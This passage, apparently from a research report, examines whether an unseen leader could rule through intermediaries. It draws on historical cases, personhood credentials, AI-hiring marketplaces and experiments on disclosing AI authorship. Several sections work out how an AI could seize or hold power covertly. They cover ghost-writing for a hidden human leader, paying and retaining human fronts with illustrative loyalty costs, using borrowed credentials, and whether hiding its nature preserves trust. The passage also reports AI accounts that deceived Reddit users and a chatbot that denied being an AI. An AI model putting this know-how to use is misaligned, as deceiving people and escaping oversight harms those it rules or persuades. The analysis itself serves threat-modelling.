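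His absence has made people doubt who is in charge. More than 20 Iranians interviewed by Reuters were worried about it, and a shopkeeper in Isfahan said people needed to see their leader even if he was injured. Iran Briefing's *مجتبی خامنه‌ای کجاست؛ و چه کسی به نام او حکومت می‌کند؟* (2026), a commentary hostile to the government, asks who writes the decrees that appoint security officials in his name. It argues that anyone with access to the process could hide their own decisions behind the leader's title.

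Even so, institutions have kept treating Khamenei as the leader. On 2 December an influential body of clerics in Qom declared him a *marja*, a religious authority whose rulings Shiites may follow. Stephen N R reports in *Unseen for nine months* that it cited his studies, his teaching and his selection as supreme leader. The office has the power to command, but outsiders can't tell how much of that power Khamenei exercises and how much the Guards do.

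### What took the place of presence

| Leader | What followers had instead | Who could vouch for the leader | Who enforced orders | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto | Working code | Nobody had to | Nobody | Influence |
| Q | Puzzles and a shared story | Site administrators | Nobody | Influence |
| Angkar | Armed local officials | Senior party members | Zone forces and secret police | Command, mostly by force |
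| Mullah Omar | A religious title and an earlier reputation | Old comrades and one messenger | Largely independent commanders | Command, rarely used |
| Mojtaba Khamenei | An office and a family name | A few senior officials | The Guards and the state | Command, perhaps by others |

In all three cases where the leader gave orders, people who had met the leader passed them on to people who hadn't. Philip II's clerks had probably never seen him either. It therefore seems possible to have authority over a whole country without being seen by everyone in it. This may require only that a few powerful people know the ruler and that others trust or fear those people.

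This arrangement gives intermediaries a great deal of power. If only one messenger can reach the leader, nobody else can tell whether the messenger is reporting an answer or inventing one. For two years after Omar died, the Taliban's leadership council needed only for people to believe he was alive.

Nakamoto's kind of record avoids this problem because anyone can check it. But it worked for software that people could test on their own computers and were free to stop using, whereas a general can't test an order to attack before carrying it out.

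These five cases are also a biased sample, because people forget faceless leaders who fail. Before Q, several other anonymous 4chan users claimed to be government insiders, under names such as FBIAnon, and few people outside the board remember them. Thousands of digital currencies have failed since bitcoin began. Some rebel groups may also have fallen apart because their leader stayed hidden, but they would have left little trace. The cases show that someone can rule unseen, but not how likely a faceless leader is to succeed. A fairer test would follow every self-declared insider on one message board for several years and count how many gained a following.

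### How far this carries over to an AI

Unlike Mullah Omar, an AI could talk to every district commander each morning instead of waiting months for a messenger, and it could sign its orders cryptographically so that nobody else could forge them. But a signature shows only which key someone used. If the company that ran the AI controlled the key, or could change what the AI said, it could issue orders in the AI's name, as Mansur did in Omar's.

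The AI would also need people to do what the Quetta council did for Omar. The council's members were his old friends and could guess what he would want. Officials would find it harder to guess what an AI wanted, even after years of dealing with it. Hired representatives could speak for it, but they would have little standing of their own.

The larger difference is that the followers of Nakamoto, Q, Omar and Khamenei all believed one or more people were behind the name. Their acceptance of a person they couldn't see doesn't show that they would accept a ruler who wasn't a person. Angkar is a closer case, since many villagers obeyed it without knowing whether it was a man, a committee or an army. But it had human gunmen in every village, and an AI would need either people like them or machines that could do their work.

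An AI might find it easier to rule in the name of a hidden human. If a leader already communicated only in writing, an AI that drafted his statements could start deciding their content, and most of his subordinates would not notice. The AI would still have to deal with anyone who expected to see him, which could be a handful of people. Omar's case suggests that some of them might help keep the secret if they benefited from it.

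A human deputy could use AI for the same purpose and keep the power for himself. Mansur had only written statements to hide his leader's death. With AI, a deputy in his position could also fake speeches in the leader's voice and video calls showing his face, and might keep the secret for much longer than Mansur's two years.

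## Identity checks and human fronts

Taliban commanders followed a leader they had never met because people they trusted spoke for him. A bank clerk, by contrast, is supposed to ask an unfamiliar customer for a passport, and an AI that passes for a person online does not have one.

### Where people have to prove who they are

Laws against money laundering require banks in most countries to verify their customers' identities. American employers must check documents showing a new worker's identity and right to work. New company directors in Britain have had to verify their identity since November 2025, but in much of the United States people can still form a company without showing identity documents. Voters must normally be on an electoral roll, and many countries also ask them for an identity card at the polling station.

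Many activities require no proof of identity. Anyone can open an email account, publish a website, hold cryptocurrency or argue about politics under an invented name, so an AI could win an audience and some money without a human front. Governments don't always check either. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that bots sent nearly 18 million comments when the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about its internet rules in 2017.

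Websites that want to keep bots out have mostly relied on puzzles, which software can now solve. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that automated traffic made up more than 53 percent of web traffic in 2025. Asking every visitor for a passport would keep more bots out, but it would also let websites keep a record of what each person reads and says.

### Proving only that one is a person

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, a form of proof of personhood that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. A country's tax office could issue one, for example.

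1. She enrols. The office checks her tax number and makes sure it hasn't already given her a credential. It can note that someone has used the number without noting which credential she received.
2. She keeps the credential on her phone. It expires after a while, so a thief or a buyer can't go on using it indefinitely.
3. When she joins an online forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
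4. The forum knows her by a pseudonym that works only there. The pseudonym stays the same when she returns, so the forum can limit her to one account and keep her out if it bans her.
5. On a dating site she has a different pseudonym. The forum, the dating site and the tax office couldn't match the two even if they pooled their records.

The nurse can have only one credential from each issuer, but she may have several issuers to choose from. Adler and colleagues prefer this to a single worldwide issuer, which would have too much power over who could use the internet. It does loosen the limit. In Porcelli's version, the number of separate visitors one person can be on a site in a given period is at most

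k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …,

where each k is the number of proofs that one of the site's accepted issuers gives each person. If a forum accepts three issuers and each gives one proof, the nurse can have three accounts. An AI that wanted 9,000 accounts there would need the help of at least 3,000 people.

The scheme assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. Adler and colleagues relied on both assumptions in 2024, but lifelike robots could undermine the first, and a mathematical discovery could undermine the second. The scheme also depends on honest issuers. A ruler who controlled the issuing office, or an AI that ran it for him, could create credentials for any number of citizens who don't exist.

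### Documents, irises and acquaintances

A credential issuer has to establish that an applicant exists and hasn't enrolled before. Government records are a convenient basis for this, because many states already try to keep exactly one record for each person. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics.

Porcelli would build on the European Union's digital identity wallets, which are apps that hold a person's official identity data. The person would show this data to one issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend on websites. The state couldn't see which sites they visited, but it could stop them from getting more tokens by revoking their identity data.

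World, formerly Worldcoin, relies on biometrics. Its device, the Orb, scans a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. This works even in countries with poor records, but people have to trust a private organisation's hardware and its handling of their data. Spain and Hong Kong had banned the project by June 2025, and Germany and Argentina had investigated it, according to Fortune (2025). The company behind it said it stored no biometric data.

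Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded that company, Tools for Humanity. *Personhood credentials* had two lead authors who also worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses the connection and says it does not endorse World.

Vouching lets existing members confirm that they know a newcomer, starting from a few people whom the issuer has checked in some other way. It doesn't require a government or a biometric scanner. Adler and colleagues think vouching can be good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that they haven't enrolled twice. For example, a man might get one credential through his church and another through his football club if the members of the two groups don't know each other. Vouching might also exclude people with few friends.

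### How many people have a credential

World is the largest of these schemes. In April 2025 it had 26.1 million World ID holders, but only 12.35 million of them had verified themselves at an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. That January, the number of verified people was 10 million. By April 2026 the company put the number at 17.9 million, about 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

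Porcelli's paper, last revised at the end of October 2026, still gives a figure of about 18 million. Either growth slowed sharply during the year or the figure was some months old. Eighteen million is about one person in 450 worldwide, so an ordinary service that turned everyone else away would lose nearly all its customers.

World is trying to get more services to use its credential. In July its foundation raised $52 million to expand the credential's use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October World launched tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

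Schemes that rely on neither a state nor a scanner have been very small. Adler and colleagues put Proof of Humanity, which uses vouching, at about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena, which tests its members, at several thousand. The European wallets could reach far more people because EU law requires every member state to provide at least one free of charge, though residents don't have to use them. Porcelli's plan would also need a registered issuer and websites willing to accept its tokens, and the wallets can't yet limit each person to a fixed number of identities.

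### What a credential leaves open

A valid credential shows that a person enrolled, but not who is using it now or who makes the decisions. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating account and then hands it to an AI agent. Porcelli accepts that websites can't tell a person from a program using that person's tokens, and only tries to limit how much the program can do.

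Some companies want to make this kind of delegation official. In March 2026, World introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents operate on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update. Axios reports that two software companies, Okta and Vercel, are working with World on ways to verify that a human approved certain actions by an AI. But someone who approves commands without understanding them, as Timothy B. Lee admitted doing, would pass the check while the AI made the decisions.

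Adler and colleagues say that attaching credentials to agents would let a marketplace suspend the person behind a cheating agent without learning that person's name. They also expect agents without a credential to look suspicious, because people with nothing to hide would normally attach theirs. An AI with nobody behind it would therefore have a reason to find someone whose credential it could use.

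An AI might not have to look hard for human credentials, because people can lend or sell theirs and thieves can steal them. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then pass them to bots. Something similar happened at Idena, which tested all its members at the same time to make sure each was a separate human. The members were real people, but Porcelli cites research showing that 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts by May 2022. "Puppeteers" ran most of the hidden pools of accounts and at best paid members for the use of their accounts.

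Idena was small, and a larger scheme with stricter checks might do better. Cryptographers have proposed credentials that are risky to lend because the borrower could steal them, but Porcelli notes that these designs are not yet part of any standard. A strict limit also gives people more reason not to lend, since someone who lends their only identity on a site can't use that site themselves.

An AI that wants thousands of identities would need thousands of willing people, whom it would have to pay and rely on. That is a serious obstacle, though it may be a smaller one for a human ruler who wants to fake a crowd of supporters, because he already has civil servants and party members he could ask.

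### People who work for AI, or think they do

A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for tasks that need a body. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. In October the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler used it to pay someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours, holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the episode and makes clear that Weiler had placed the advertisement himself.

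The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 of the site's listings from the end of May. The requester was labeled as a human in 676 of them, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in the rest. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names. Two rival markets had one listing in total.

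Labels that identify a requester as human are also unreliable. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 listings from February and found that 99 had arrived through channels meant for software, although the site had labelled all 99 requesters as human. The channel doesn't settle who decided to post a listing, because a person can use a software channel and an AI can use an ordinary web page. One account with the name of a coding assistant had posted parts of a larger job in a pattern that looked automated, but Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out a human operator.

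These markets are better evidence about workers. The 303 listings drew 50,953 applications, although requesters had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. Another listing, in Porto, offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, and someone did it without being told why. Many people will apparently follow a stranger's odd but harmless instructions for a small sum. Fewer might agree to sign a contract or open a bank account, because doing so could get them into trouble later.

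So far, people have done longer-term work for AI managers in experiments. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, opened a San Francisco shop where an AI called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

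In August, newspapers reported that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). After several warnings it recommended dismissal, and humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). So the AI had a good deal of influence over who worked in the shop, but the company kept the power to dismiss people.

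Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026) recounts that the baristas later filled a "Hall of Shame" shelf, visible to customers, with Mona's strangest purchases. They evidently kept working there without admiring their manager. It is less clear whether they would have taken the job without a human company behind it.

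An AI can also act as a front for humans. Rogue Agents, a small online business, presents an AI persona called Morpheus as its chief executive. But humans decide anything that involves money or commitments, according to the firm's own article, *The first 3 jobs to hand an AI agent* (2026). Customers who dealt only with Morpheus might overestimate how much power it has.

In the shop, the café and Rogue Agents, people set up the project and can end it. The marketplace listings are more ambiguous. They show that an AI with its own purpose and some money would find people to do simple jobs, but not that an AI has hired anyone for such a purpose.

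### What would keep a front loyal

A requester doesn't need much loyalty from someone hired to hold a sign for two hours. RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow until the work is done, and requesters can ask for evidence. In YeckehZaare's sample, requesters demanded a photograph in 37 percent of listings and wanted something that identified the worker in 31 percent, and 19 percent of listings involved repeated work or checks. An AI could use such evidence to confirm that the worker had held the sign, but not to find out what he would do next year with a company registered in his name.

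A person who fronts a company for an AI is its legal owner, so he can sell the company or empty its account. A human who puts property in a friend's name may be able to sue if the friend keeps it, and often has relatives or mutual friends who can pressure the friend. An AI without legal standing can't sue, so it would have to ensure that the front gains more by staying honest than by stealing.

Suppose a human front holds a company worth $1 million for an AI, which pays him $50,000 a year, starting next year. If each year of delay reduces a payment's value to him by 10 percent, his future pay is worth $45,000 + $40,500 + … = $450,000, so he would gain more by stealing the company. To prevent this, the AI would have to pay him more than about $111,000 a year, or 11 percent of the company's value, which could use up most of the profit of many businesses. These numbers are illustrative and assume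 a front who cares only about money and faces no penalty for stealing.

Dividing the company among ten fronts would not lower the total cost, because each would still want 11 percent of his share. It would also make the secret more likely to come out. If each front has a 1 percent chance of talking in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one talks within ten years is about 10 percent with one front and 63 percent with ten.

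The AI could hide its role better by not telling its human fronts that they work for an AI. A man who thinks his employer is a foreign investor can't reveal the secret, but he can still steal the company, and he may be more willing to do so if the investor never appears in person.

Someone who already campaigns for AI rights might look after an AI's money faithfully and without pay, out of devotion, though such a person would be hard to replace. A front who had knowingly lied to a bank would have another reason to keep quiet, though a prosecutor could offer him a lighter sentence for talking.

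The most effective way an AI could keep a selfish front honest is to make the company worth little without the AI. If the business has $50,000 in the bank and earns everything else from work the AI does each day, the front can steal only the $50,000. By the same calculation, about $5,600 a year would be enough to stop him from taking it. This works only while the front can't get the same work done elsewhere. Once another AI can do it for less, he can switch suppliers and keep the business.

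## What happens to trust and persuasion when AI authorship is known

If a person fronting for an AI talked to a prosecutor or a newspaper, people would learn that the AI had been making the decisions. They might reconsider its arguments, stop trusting whoever had spoken for it, or both. A reader can check an argument for a new tax without knowing who wrote it, but a promise to pay soldiers next year is worth something only if they trust whoever makes it. Leaders make promises and give orders as well as argue, so losing trust could hurt them even if their arguments still worked.

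### Whether the argument still persuades

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. Of the people who saw no label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message and 31 percent thought an AI had, so the AI label must have told many readers something they wouldn't have guessed. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

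Conversations with a chatbot gave a similar result. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief of theirs with a chatbot that argued against it. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for the conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. Calling the chatbot an AI rather than an "expert", which many participants took to mean a person, made no significant difference.

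But in a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the label mattered a lot. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, report that confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human. The researchers had expected the AI to do better because it would seem more neutral, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. The analysis left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Such people may be harder to persuade, although they started out about as confident in their beliefs as the others. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to who is speaking when their own health is at stake, or that they have become warier of AI. If the first explanation is right, the same could be true of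 taxes, policing and war, the main subjects a ruler has to talk about.

An older experiment, reported by Xueming Luo and colleagues in 2019, found a much larger effect in a financial company's sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A voice chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as experienced staff. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80 percent, and customers were curt with it. Talking machines were less familiar then, so the drop might be smaller today. The results also differ because customers can cut a sales call short, while people in a survey experiment have agreed to read the message or stay for the conversation. The label experiments therefore measure how an argument affects people who hear it out, not how many people would listen to an AI.

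### Showing people what the AI is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 adults in Britain in the week before the requirement took effect. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign.

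| What participants saw | Average change in attitude, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect, but 98 or 99 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from it. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people learned that they had mistaken an AI for a person. Participants did learn something from the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Those who saw the instructions argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

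Two other experiments found that people resist persuasion more when they learn of a chatbot's bias or hidden aim. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. An interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation cut the change in their beliefs by 78 percent.

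In both experiments, people got the warning before or while the AI argued with them. Followers of a hidden AI leader would get it years later, after they had formed their opinions and perhaps repeated them to friends, so they would probably keep some of them.

One experiment suggests that people can trust an AI less and still believe it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people describe a real quarrel from their own lives to a chatbot that took their side. Telling them it was an AI changed nothing. When a banner warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, they trusted it slightly less and were less inclined to use it again. But they were just as sure they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make things better. People may be especially reluctant to give up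 flattering beliefs. If an AI had convinced its followers that their enemies were to blame for everything, they might abandon it on learning what it was but still blame those enemies.

### Whether people still trust the source

Trust in the source seems more fragile. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments, and in all of them people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that he used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work didn't help. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

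Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower legitimacy, by which they mean that work seems less proper when a person has left part of it to a machine. This is different from believing that someone has no right to command, but the two could be connected for people in office. A judge who let an AI write his rulings might seem to have given away a job that the law had entrusted to him.

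All these experiments are about people who use AI, so they apply most directly to a human ruler. If voters learned that AI had written a president's speeches, he might lose some of their trust, but he would still be a person they elected. An AI that had posed as the president would have no such status to rely on.

The effect of disclosing AI authorship depends on when people are told. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, tested public health messages on 1,500 people, who did not suspect that AI was involved unless someone told them. Those who knew from the start found the messages less credible and retained 17 percent less of the information, but they did not think less of the institution behind the messages. Those who learned about the AI only afterwards had much less trust in the source. An AI leader that was open about being an AI might therefore have trouble getting people to listen,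 but one that hid it would risk losing their trust when they found out.

Whether an AI leader would keep more trust by hiding what it is depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose people's trust in the leader starts at 100. Admitting from the start that it is an AI lowers trust by 16, the same amount the professor lost by using AI, and being exposed lowers it by 50, an invented figure. Hiding then leaves the leader with more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 32 percent. If the chance is 5 percent each year, the cumulative chance passes 32 percent in the eighth year. But the students still had a human professor, and an AI would probably lose more than 16 by admitting what it was. If it lost 40, hiding would leave it with more trust on average for more than 30 years. An AI that expected people to reject it outright would have little to lose by hiding.

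Disclosure laws could help an AI that broke them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which putting warnings on some online posts made the others seem more credible. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. If most companies obeyed Article 50, people might start to assume that anything without a label came from a person. The duty to label falls on the companies that provide AI systems, so it would do little about an AI that had escaped its provider's control.

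### What people did when they found out

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran dozens of AI accounts there. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience.

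The accounts were persuasive while members didn't know that AI wrote the comments. The Decoder reports that their 1,783 comments earned 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13. Members award a delta to a comment that changes their view.

The forum's moderators told its members about the secret AI experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Members wrote about 1,500 comments under the announcement. Some were about trust, and a researcher at Cornell University asked whether people on the forum could still believe they weren't talking to bots. The exposure could also hurt honest members, because nobody could be sure they were human.

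Readers of Retraction Watch disagreed about whether AI authorship should matter. One asked why anyone cared who had written the words if they had an effect. Another answered that changing one's mind depended on feeling that one was talking to a real person. Each is right about a different kind of comment. An argument about the cost of public transport is as strong as it was before readers learned that an AI wrote it. But an account that claimed to have seen something as a trauma counsellor was offering the counsellor's experience as evidence, and that experience was invented. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect a label to weaken personal-sounding AI messages more than the factual ones they tested. A leader exposed as an AI would lose more support if it had won followers with a story of childhood poverty than if it had won them with statistics.

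Exposure may matter less when followers want only entertainment. In September 2026, LADbible's *Truth behind viral influencer dubbed 'every guy's dream girl'* (2026) revealed that an Australian influencer was AI-generated. Her posts targeted fly-in fly-out workers, who travel by plane to jobs at remote sites such as mines. Someone who follows such an account for the pictures still gets them after the exposure. Some AI influencers attract attention even though the press calls them artificial. *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026) profiled several, including Shudu Gram and Milla Sofia.

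Learning that a writer was an AI feels more personal when the reader thought of it as a friend. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week without knowing that one was an AI. They trusted the AI more than the human. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 percent did so for the AI, compared with 18 percent for the human. The AI denied being an AI when people asked. One participant grew suspicious because its answers were so kind, but believed it when it claimed to be typing between work projects, and said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

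Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. They had evidently noticed clues and explained them away. The group was small and mostly from around a university, and the researchers had asked them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Still, the result suggests that a hidden AI leader could survive considerable private suspicion, as long as nobody gave its followers a reason to look at the clues together.

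### What a hidden AI leader would risk

A newspaper report would give them that reason. Each follower would learn the truth and know that the others had too. As in Kuran's model of revolutions, they could then reveal in a day doubts they had hidden for years. Officers who had obeyed only because they expected everyone else to obey would have to reconsider what the others would do.

Some followers might stay anyway, as most of the Taliban did when Mullah Omar's death became public. An AI that paid its officials well, or ran systems they couldn't do without, might keep them after its other followers left. It could also deny the report, and people who had taken risks for it might prefer to believe the denial.

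An AI that was open about its nature would avoid this danger. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o always knew it was an AI, so nobody could turn them against it by revealing that. They could still discover that it was hiding an aim from them, and the British experiment suggests that this would do more harm than an AI label.

None of these experiments shows how people would respond after a relationship of many years. Most lasted a few minutes. Even the longest, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), lasted only three months, and its participants knew they were using an AI in a study. For the last eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This changed their views only about a tenth as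 much as one openly persuasive conversation changed other people's. The subject rarely came up, and four in ten of the chatbot's users never saw it mention the policy. Its users overall trusted it about as much as other participants trusted the ordinary version, but rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A leader would have far more openings, because its followers come to hear about politics. But it would also have to keep a secret from people who pay close attention to everything it says.

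It is hard to guess how such people would take the news. Some might decide that ten years of kept promises were what they had cared about, while others might feel more betrayed the longer they had believed in it. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that deceives people for ten years. A real exposure could provide some evidence if someone had spent months beforehand recording the followers' donations, attendance and willingness to carry out requests, and kept recording them afterwards. Follower counts alone would be a poor guide, since people may keep following an exposed AI out of curiosity but never do anything for it again.
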